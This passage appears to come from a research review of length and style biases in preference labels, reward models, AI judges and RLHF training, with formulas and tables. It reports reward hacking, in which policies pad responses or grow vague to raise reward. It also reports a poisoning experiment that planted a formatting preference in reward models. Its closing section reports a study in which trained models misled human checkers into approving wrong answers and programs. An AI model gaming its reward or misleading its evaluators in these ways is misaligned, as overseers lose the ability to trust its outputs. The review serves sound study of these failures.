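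The task format also changes the labels. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses in two ways, by rating each response from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two. The same student reached the same verdict both times in only 60% of cases, counting "no preference" as a verdict. Students agreed with one another about equally well in both formats, so the study found no sign that comparisons produce better data than ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't report results on length, but their findings suggest that a bias measured in comparisons may be larger or smaller in ratings.

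### What annotators read before choosing

Annotators could favor longer responses partly because they don't finish reading them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) asked 300 Prolific participants to judge which of two responses was more helpful. All the text on the screen was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal a few words at a time. Their mouse movements gave a rough record of what they read, without eye-tracking equipment. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and each person earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs.

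Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues think people often recognize the worse response early and stop reading it. Stopping early can be sensible if the first sentence shows that the response has misunderstood the question, but it is riskier if the skipped part contains a correction or a serious error.

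Participants reread some of the text in 54% of judgments. They returned to the response they chose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%. When they reread anything, they finished on the response they chose 74% of the time. They may have been confirming a decision they had nearly made, or they may have stopped as soon as a second look convinced them.

The study didn't test whether participants preferred longer responses. The chosen responses averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130, a small difference given how much lengths varied, and the researchers had excluded the longest 10% of items. But blurring hides the words and not the amount of text, so participants could compare lengths before reading. Someone who then skips the ending knows that the longer response contains more, but not whether the extra text is useful or true. In the flag example, even a hasty reader would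 see the wrong date because it is in the first sentence. If it came at the end, after the parliamentary debate, some annotators might choose the long response without reading far enough to see the error.

Skimming didn't necessarily lead to worse labels. Pairs of participants who agreed had read about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57%). Those who agreed reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth more between the two responses. But agreement doesn't show that the labels were accurate, since two people who both judge by length will agree. The method also slows reading, which may have led people to skip more than they normally would.

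### How much of the preference is a mistake

The raw win rates of 58% to 69% overstate length bias, because some of the longer responses were more useful or came from a stronger model.

The Arena regression removes one of these reasons, because its weight of 0.249 allows for each model's overall strength. If length differences are roughly normally distributed, the average difference in a pair is about 0.8 standard deviations, and the longer response should win about 55% of the time between equally strong models. The raw figure for Arena votes cast in the summer of 2024 was at least 58%. So length, together with any useful content that comes with it, explains perhaps five of the eight points above an even split. The true bias in a typical Arena pair is probably between zero and five points. It could be larger if longer responses tended to have less useful content, because users' dislike of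 padding would then hide part of their preference for length.

Other evidence suggests that the bias can disappear or even reverse. People tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues mildly disfavored exaggerated features such as extra length, perhaps because the exaggeration was easy to notice. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones only 39% of the time, even though ChatGPT's were more verbose. More than half of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, so programmers may disregard length when they can tell the code is wrong.

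MultiPref annotators may have a larger bias toward length than Arena users, since the more verbose response won at least 65% of the time. But no comparable estimate controls for model strength, so it isn't clear how much of that lead the longer responses deserved. The evidence on assertive wording is better in this respect because the researchers checked the facts. The crowdworkers clearly made mistakes, though the small sample makes it hard to say how many were due to tone.

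Even a five-percentage-point bias toward longer responses would be almost impossible to see in one annotator's work. An annotator who labels 40 equally good pairs would choose the longer response about 22 times instead of 20, which could easily happen by chance. In a dataset of 40,000 such pairs, the longer response would win about 2,000 more times than it would without the bias, and a reward model could easily learn that pattern.

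## How reward models and AI judges learn the cues

The annotators' bias toward length seems modest, perhaps a few percentage points for a typical pair of chatbot responses. A reward model trained on their labels can still rely on length more than they did, because length is much easier to measure than quality.

### A length weight from unbiased annotators

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Every response has a quality and a length, both measured in standard deviations, and the correlation between them is 0.3. Annotators rate responses purely by quality. The reward model can measure length exactly, but its estimate of quality contains random error with the same variance as quality itself. (The annotators give ratings here, instead of choosing between two responses, to keep the arithmetic simple.) If S is the noisy estimate of quality and L is length, the best linear prediction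 of the ratings is

$$r = 0.48\,S + 0.16\,L$$

The model gives length a weight of 0.16, although the annotators gave it none. Length improves the model's predictions because S is often wrong. When a long response has a low S, part of the low estimate is probably error, since long responses tend to be better. Using length raises the share of variance that the model can predict from 50% to 52%, so training favors using it even though the gain is small.

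With a correlation of ρ between quality and length, and an error variance of v, the two weights are

$$w_S = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+v-\rho^2}, \qquad w_L = \frac{\rho\,v}{1+v-\rho^2}$$

The table keeps ρ at 0.3 and varies the error:

| Error variance (v) | Weight on quality estimate | Weight on length | Correlation of scores with length | Extra length worth one unit of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | – |
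| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.8 |

The annotators' ratings correlate with length at 0.30 in every row, so any error makes the model's scores correlate more strongly with length than the ratings did. In the last row, padding a response by less than one standard deviation of length makes up for a full standard deviation of lost quality.

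If the annotators do have a length bias, it adds to the weight the reward model already puts on length. A bias of 0.1 would raise the weight in the third row from 0.16 to 0.26. Annotators who sometimes choose at random weaken the evidence for quality and length alike, so the balance between the two stays roughly the same. Even without annotator bias, the reward model puts extra weight on length because it has difficulty judging quality. In the flag example, any model can detect that one response is nearly eight times as long as the other, but it may not have learned that the right year is 1965.

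Giving length this weight is a sensible way to predict ratings of responses like those in the training data. It fails when something makes responses longer without making them better.

The illustration assumes that length is some evidence of quality, which Lamparth and colleagues also treat as a condition for the problems they describe. It also assumes that models judge quality less reliably than surface features. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second assumption. In that study, 21 AI judges compared pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as specificity and clarity. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Part of that gap is probably due to selection, because a disagreement about accuracy is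 one reason for two judges to choose different winners.

### People and models on the same rewritten pairs

To show that reward models over-weight a cue, researchers need people and models to judge the same responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features: length, structure (lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. They took 100 questions for each feature and had GPT-4o write counterfactual pairs, using the double rewriting from *RATE* to cancel out accidental changes. Most questions came from Chatbot Arena, but for sycophancy they generated questions containing an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy".

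Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the people were screened crowdworkers from the United States and Britain, who judged no more than three pairs per study and had to justify each choice in writing. The vagueness questions needed expert knowledge of language processing, so Bharadwaj and colleagues judged those pairs themselves, which is a weakness because they knew what they were testing. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then evaluated the same pairs.

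The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five features. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, so they were close to indifferent to something people clearly disliked. On lists, the models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often, and the two disagreed in only 12.6% of cases. A model's strong preference for a surface feature is therefore not enough to show that it departs from human preferences.

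The human votes on length were less decisive than a majority verdict suggests. The published agreement rate of 71.9%, which counts a 3-to-0 vote as 1 and a 2-to-1 vote as two-thirds, implies that only about one pair in six got a unanimous verdict. Three people voting at random between two options would be unanimous one time in four, though the option of calling a tie makes unanimity rarer. With votes this noisy, even an excellent model would often disagree with the majority on a particular pair. The overall rates are more trustworthy, but random votes pull the human figure towards 50%, so people may dislike the longer versions more than 33.7% suggests.

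### Rewritten pairs and natural pairs

On the rewritten pairs, the features' average correlation with choices was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but the two correlations have opposite signs. On these pairs, the models favored features that people did not, rather than exaggerating a human preference.

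Bharadwaj and colleagues analyzed 2,500 natural pairs from the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Jargon may tend to appear in answers that are good for other reasons, which would explain why it was slightly preferred in natural pairs but clearly disliked in rewritten ones. A model that can't fully detect those reasons will partly reward the jargon itself, much as the model in the illustration rewards length.

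Length itself fits this explanation less well. The correlation between people's choices and length was about the same in the natural pairs as in the rewritten ones, where people usually chose the shorter version, so the labels in the sample don't seem to have favored length. The four reward models may have acquired their preference for length from the language models they started from, or by learning to prefer features that often accompany length, such as lists. The sample is also a small part of a collection of about 80,000 pairs, and the labels in the rest may favor length.

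### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the models with more data. They took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to show that feature heavily, and kept the original label. From these new pairs, the model learns to prefer a good plain answer to a worse one with, say, extra jargon. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to retrain a model.

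Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The average hides large differences between the features. This table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
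| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. The models had favored structure and sycophancy no more than people did, so reducing that preference either had no effect or worsened the match with human preferences.

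After retraining, the models chose the longer version 15 points less often, but their disagreement with people fell by only 3 points, which could be chance. Switching from the longer to the shorter version in a random 15% of pairs would have reduced disagreement by about 5 points, because people preferred the shorter version in about two-thirds of pairs, so two-thirds of the switches would have been right and one-third wrong. The retrained models did no better than this, so retraining seems to have weakened their preference for length in general without teaching them when the extra words were useful.

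### How little biased data it takes

A cue can have a large effect even when it is uncommon in the labels. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, showed this by planting a preference for formatting. They took a public dataset of AI-labeled responses and deleted every example that contained the format being tested, either lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs of responses that were identical except that the winner had the format. They trained reward models on the mixture and tested them on 200 new pairs that differed only in formatting.

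| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to move the reward model from no preference to choosing lists 71.5% of the time.

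These conditions made a bias unusually easy to learn. The responses in a planted pair differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the label, whereas ordinary responses differ in hundreds of ways that can affect the choice. Zhang and colleagues also deleted all other examples of the format, so no pair remained in which a list lost. Real annotators' preferences are weaker and less consistent, but the experiment makes it plausible that a reward model could learn a bias of a few points from tens of thousands of labels.

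Removing the examples doesn't eliminate the bias either. The model that had seen no bold text in this training still chose the bold version in 57.5% of 200 pairs, though that is only just outside the range expected by chance.

### Reward models that penalize length

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then lengthened the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should pick the short and long correct solutions over the incorrect one equally often.

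The oldest of the five, a 2023 model based on the small network DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length. It usually chose correctly when the correct solution was the longer one, apparently because it was rewarding length.

Several of the newer models did worse when the correct solution was the long one, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity. Some penalty for length may be reasonable, since a grade-school problem doesn't need a 477-word solution, but it shouldn't be large enough to make a model prefer a wrong answer.

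The direction of the length effect can also depend on the material. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalized long math solutions, tended to give higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench2, a broader test. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Longer responses may have been better on that test, so the 0.27 doesn't necessarily reflect bias.

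Comparing responses to the same prompt gives a fairer measure of length bias. Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 prompts, and the absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt averaged only 0.10 across the five models. This suggests that length bias in the better reward models is now fairly small. That agrees with the illustration, where the weight on length shrinks as a model gets better at judging quality, but the curated training data could equally explain the small bias.

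These models seem to represent length in a simple way. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's internal activations for long and short responses, then removed that one direction from the activations before the model computed a score. Using a direction derived from 293 other prompts of the same kind, they reduced the average correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. The same technique didn't work for sycophancy, because removing the tendency to agree with mistaken users also made the models agree less with users who were right.

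Confidence also biased all five models. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. The models also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same wrong answer with one. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues penalized hesitation too, so reward models may learn this bias from people.

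### AI judges compared with people

Early AI judges had a stronger preference for length than people did. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge conversations that people had already compared. The AI judges mostly agreed with people who had chosen the longer response, and much less with people who had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues measured the bias as

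$$P(\text{judge disagrees}\mid\text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees}\mid\text{person chose longer})$$

The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect judge, because each comparison had only one human label and some labels are wrong. Suppose the longer response is really better in 60% of pairs and people choose wrongly in 17%, which would make two people agree about 72% of the time. Mistakes would then make up 24% of the choices favoring the shorter response, but only 12% of those favoring the longer one. A judge that was always right would therefore show a gap of about 0.11. The bias Saito and colleagues found is probably real, but smaller than they reported.

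Zhang and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4 favors length more than people do. Preferred responses were 20% longer than rejected ones in Chatbot Arena votes and 36% longer in GPT-4's judgments for AlpacaEval. But the two datasets contain different responses. In a third dataset, also labeled by GPT-4, preferred responses were only 13% longer. GPT-4 had rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately for that dataset, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may have reduced the bias. The gap can be small when people and the model judge the same responses, as the non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo did in MultiPref.

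More recent judges differ from one another. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer response minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one:

| AI judge | Bias toward the longer response |
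|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the two negative scores are too close to zero to establish a preference for brevity. In another 25 pairs, where the shorter response had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. So the judges without a length bias apparently distinguished missing content from missing filler.

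Soumik had two annotators judge 30 pairs in which the same text appeared with and without formatting, but didn't have people judge the padded pairs. The annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly reports that people and AI judges both prefer responses with diverse citations, and that the AI judges' preference is stronger.

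The most optimistic result comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 comparisons from the MT-Bench benchmark. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias is now much reduced, at least with the one set of instructions they used.

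The calculation behind that figure may not measure what it was meant to. All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly preferred padded responses in his test, had a correlation of only 0.0025. All 21 correlations lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103, which is a suspiciously narrow range, because chance alone should move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction in a sample of this size. And since longer answers are often better, even an unbiased judge would normally show some positive correlation.

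Other studies from late 2026 still find a strong association with length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the models that wrote the summaries had to rewrite them to a fixed length, the slightly longer one won 57%. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in an AI judge's ranking of answers to the same question. The longer summaries and answers may have been more useful, so neither result is a measure of bias.

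After Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths, little separated the summaries, and the judges often chose by position. When forced to choose, they picked the same slot before and after the two summaries swapped places in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually picked the slot next to the article. Zarei and colleagues interpret this as the judges falling back on position when differences in quality are hard to detect. The same should hold for length under the noisy-quality illustration, where a cue gains weight as the evidence about quality gets worse.

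Whether a preference for length makes an AI judge less accurate depends on the data. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred responses were more verbose in one public dataset, Nectar, and less verbose in another, PPE Best-of-K. A judge that favors length equally on both will look well calibrated on the first and biased on the second. Cao and colleagues also estimated how much weight each of 21 judges gave to each attribute. Each judge's weights were very stable, but they differed considerably between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. A developer who labels a whole dataset with a single AI judge therefore builds that judge's weights into every pair, whereas the quirks of individual annotators at least partly cancel out.

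## How training against a reward model lengthens responses

A reward model that only slightly favors length can make a policy write much longer responses. An annotator chooses between two existing responses, but training changes which responses the policy writes, and keeps pushing the policy towards higher reward until the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

### From a small slope to a large shift

Suppose the lengths of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The reward adds w for each unit of length, and the rest of the reward is independent of length. In the exact solution to the training objective, the policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β). The part of the reward that is independent of length contributes the same average factor at every length, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The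 new distribution of length is therefore

$$p_{\text{new}}(L) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{wL}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-\mu-ws^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The second step completes the square in L. The result is a normal distribution with the same spread as before, and its mean has moved by

$$\Delta = \frac{w s^2}{\beta}$$

If the unit of length is 100 tokens (about 75 English words), and w = 0.2, s = 1 and β = 0.1, the shift is 0.2 × 1 / 0.1 = 2 units, or 200 extra tokens. Halving β to 0.05 doubles the shift to 400 tokens.

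A slope of 0.2 would be hard to notice in the labels, because under the Bradley–Terry model a response 100 tokens longer than an equally good one would win 55% of the time. Yet after training with β = 0.1, the average response would be longer than 98% of those the policy produced before training.

The shift is large because the penalty is very small at first. Moving the mean by d units raises the reward by wd and the penalty by βd²/(2s²). In the example, the first 100 tokens add 0.2 to the reward and only 0.05 to the penalty. At 200 tokens the totals are 0.4 and 0.2, and from there each further token adds more to the penalty than to the reward.

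For a given spread of lengths, the amount of lengthening depends only on the ratio of w to β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore lengthen a policy's responses by different amounts.

### Where the simple case breaks

Longer responses are often better, so the rest of the reward usually isn't independent of length. If the two are jointly normal with covariance c, the shift becomes

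$$\Delta = \frac{w s^2 + c}{\beta}$$

The growth from c accompanies something else that raises the reward, such as completeness, and users may welcome the longer responses. A rise in average length is therefore not enough to show reward hacking.

Real lengths also have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred responses in Anthropic's public dataset of conversations average 80 tokens, with a standard deviation of 74. An exponential distribution, which thins out slowly, is a closer match. If a policy started with exponentially distributed lengths averaging 80 tokens, the values of w and β in the example would give no finite answer. With each extra token, the reward would raise the probability by about 2%, while the original probability would fall by only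 1.2%. Responses would grow until they reached the maximum length the developers allow.

The slope may not be constant either. Zhao and colleagues found that reward flattened among longer responses, which would slow the growth in length. Training runs also often end before the policy reaches the exact solution.

### A reward for length alone

The best-known evidence that length drives the gains from training is *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They trained a reward model on each of three datasets, then used each reward model to train a policy based on Llama-7B, a small open model. The labels in WebGPT came from human annotators, and those in Stack came from upvotes on technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair, and the rejected response came from a prompt that asked for an unhelpful one.

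| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

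The labels favored longer responses only modestly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the models continued to give similar scores to both responses in most training pairs. Where the scores differed widely, the pairs the models ranked correctly were mostly ones in which the label favored the longer response, and the pairs they ranked incorrectly were mostly ones in which it favored the shorter.

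To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted responses into groups spanning 20 tokens in length and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so the table lists 2% as the share of the gain not explained by length. That figure is uncertain because training lengthened the responses so much that few groups contained responses from both before and after training. A second run with a stronger KL penalty had more overlap, and the share was 15%, so most of the gain still came from length.

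Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{\text{target}} - 1\right|$$

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies trained toward these targets beat the starting policy about as often as policies trained on human or synthetic preferences did. With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

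The judges' preferences seem to have depended on more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of the time with responses averaging 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy raised the average to 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Length-only training without the KL penalty produced an average of 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Training toward a length target can apparently improve content to some extent.

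The win rates come from language models that imitate human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have their own length bias. The experiment gives strong evidence that the learned rewards had little advantage over a length target by this measure, but it is less certain whether people would have agreed.

These results are also a rough test of the formula, under which tripling β from 0.04 to 0.12 should cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT the growth fell much further, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack it hardly fell (54 to 47), perhaps because responses were already close to the maximum length, and on RLCD it rose slightly (35 to 38). The formula explains how a small slope can have a large effect, but it poorly predicts how many tokens a particular run will add.

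### Features that the labels barely favor

Training can exaggerate other features as well as length. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three tasks, one of which was summarizing Reddit posts. Training doubled the length of the summaries, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. It also doubled the length of the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with the original post, although the data showed a similarly slight preference for copying.

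In the preference data for a dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses used a certain list format. After training against three of the five reward models, the share rose to roughly 50%. A developer who checked the labels for an overall preference for lists would have found none, and so would have had no warning of the increase.

Training lengthens responses only when the reward favors length. The third task rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article, and training shortened the summaries and removed many of their numbers. A summary with fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict its source, so being vague was an easy way to score well.

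Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether combining several reward models would prevent this. They trained five models from different random starting points and combined their scores, which helped overall. When they used the average score to pick the best of several summaries, their pick beat the starting policy's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a typical single model. But optimizing for the combined score still doubled the length of summaries and produced lists, because all five models made similar mistakes.

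In the length formula, if five reward models have slopes between 0.1 and 0.3, their average has a slope of about 0.2, so it still favors longer responses. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, errors that differ between its members cancel, but the policy converges on whatever the shared bias favors.

### Direct preference optimization

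Responses also get longer under DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In Park and colleagues' two datasets, preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in the conversations, and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the Reddit summaries). The trained policies wrote responses about twice as long. Smaller values of β gave longer responses, as the formula predicts.

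Within the first tenth of a pass through the conversation data, responses became almost twice as long as the starting policy's. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, while length kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy quickly learned to exploit GPT-4's preference for length and then failed to learn subtler features.

They also examined DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained policy is to write a response than the starting policy. On responses from the preference data, this reward had little or no correlation with length. On responses that the trained policy wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance. A constant slope between length and reward can't account for this difference. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe the general problem that strong optimization pushes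 a policy towards unfamiliar responses, where the reward is least reliable.

Part of the correlation probably comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. The reward is a sum over tokens, and a policy tends to generate tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the starting policy did. Each token therefore adds a little to the sum on average, so longer responses tend to have higher implicit rewards. Any policy that had changed during training would show some correlation with length, even if it had no preference for length. This doesn't explain why the responses doubled in length, but it makes the 30% to 46% weaker evidence about the cause.

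### Newer chat models

The models in these studies are small and old, and reward models have improved since, but *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that length still grows. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two open models released in 2025, on prompts from Chatbot Arena, with a reward model from the same year. They used GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt and training favors those that score above the group's average.

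Li and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with a version called GR3, which discounts the reward for long responses:

$$\hat{R} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here ℓ is the length of the response and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. A response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. Because the discount multiplies the reward, a bad response with a reward near zero gains almost nothing by being short. This table gives benchmark scores, with average tokens per response in brackets:

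| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

Ordinary training with GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard-Auto. With GR3's discount, responses stayed the same length and scored slightly higher, so the extra 1,165 tokens brought no measurable benefit on the benchmark. Responses grew longer early in GR3 training and then became shorter, while under GRPO they kept growing.

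This result is more encouraging than the one from 2023, when Singhal and colleagues found that little of the reward gain on WebGPT remained once they compared responses of equal length. Here the benchmark score rose by almost 16 points with no change in length, so the policy must have learned something from the newer reward model besides writing longer responses. It is harder to say what it learned, because AI judges produce both benchmark scores and may share other biases with the reward model, such as a bias toward confident wording, that training could exploit instead of length.

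Even a small correlation between length and reward can be enough to produce the doubling. Fein and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.10 within a prompt, across five reward models. If length and reward are jointly normal, a correlation of ρ shifts the average length by ρσ/β standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With σ = 1 and β = 0.05, a correlation of 0.10 shifts it by two standard deviations.

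### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which has also made their outputs longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that average output length has grown about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models. Length bias is a poor explanation for most of the growth in reasoning. When a program checks the final answer to a math problem, length itself adds no reward, so w is zero. Length grows through c, because working through more steps makes a correct answer more likely.

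Cutting the reasoning short can therefore lower accuracy substantially. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO scored 41.0% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, using about 12,900 tokens per problem. Training that cut responses off at a fixed limit reduced their length to about 3,400 tokens, and the score fell to 32.5%. On MATH500, a set of easier problems, a similar cut from about 5,800 tokens to 1,400 lowered the score only from 87.2% to 86.5%.

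Some reasoning is still wasted. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO training increased the average response on MATH500 from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 without changing the score of 92.1%. GR3 reached 94.0% with 1,764 tokens. On AIME 2024, GR3 scored 60.1% with 7,923 tokens, while GRPO scored 57.1% with 11,079. DatologyAI similarly found that ordinary wordiness never improved accuracy in models that answer questions about images. Longer reasoning beat the company's concise models in four of eight skill areas at 2 billion parameters and in one of eight at 4 billion. The company sells the kind of data curation that produced the concise models, so it has an interest in this result.

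Wasted reasoning uses time and computing power, but unlike padding in a chat response, it doesn't raise the score from a checker unless the final answer is right.

### More convincing wrong answers

Developers can easily notice when responses get longer and do something about it. Training could also make wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them, which would be much harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a policy answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

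Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them. For this task, the researchers trained one policy with a task-specific reward model and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The reward for programming depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

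| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the policies' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained policy.

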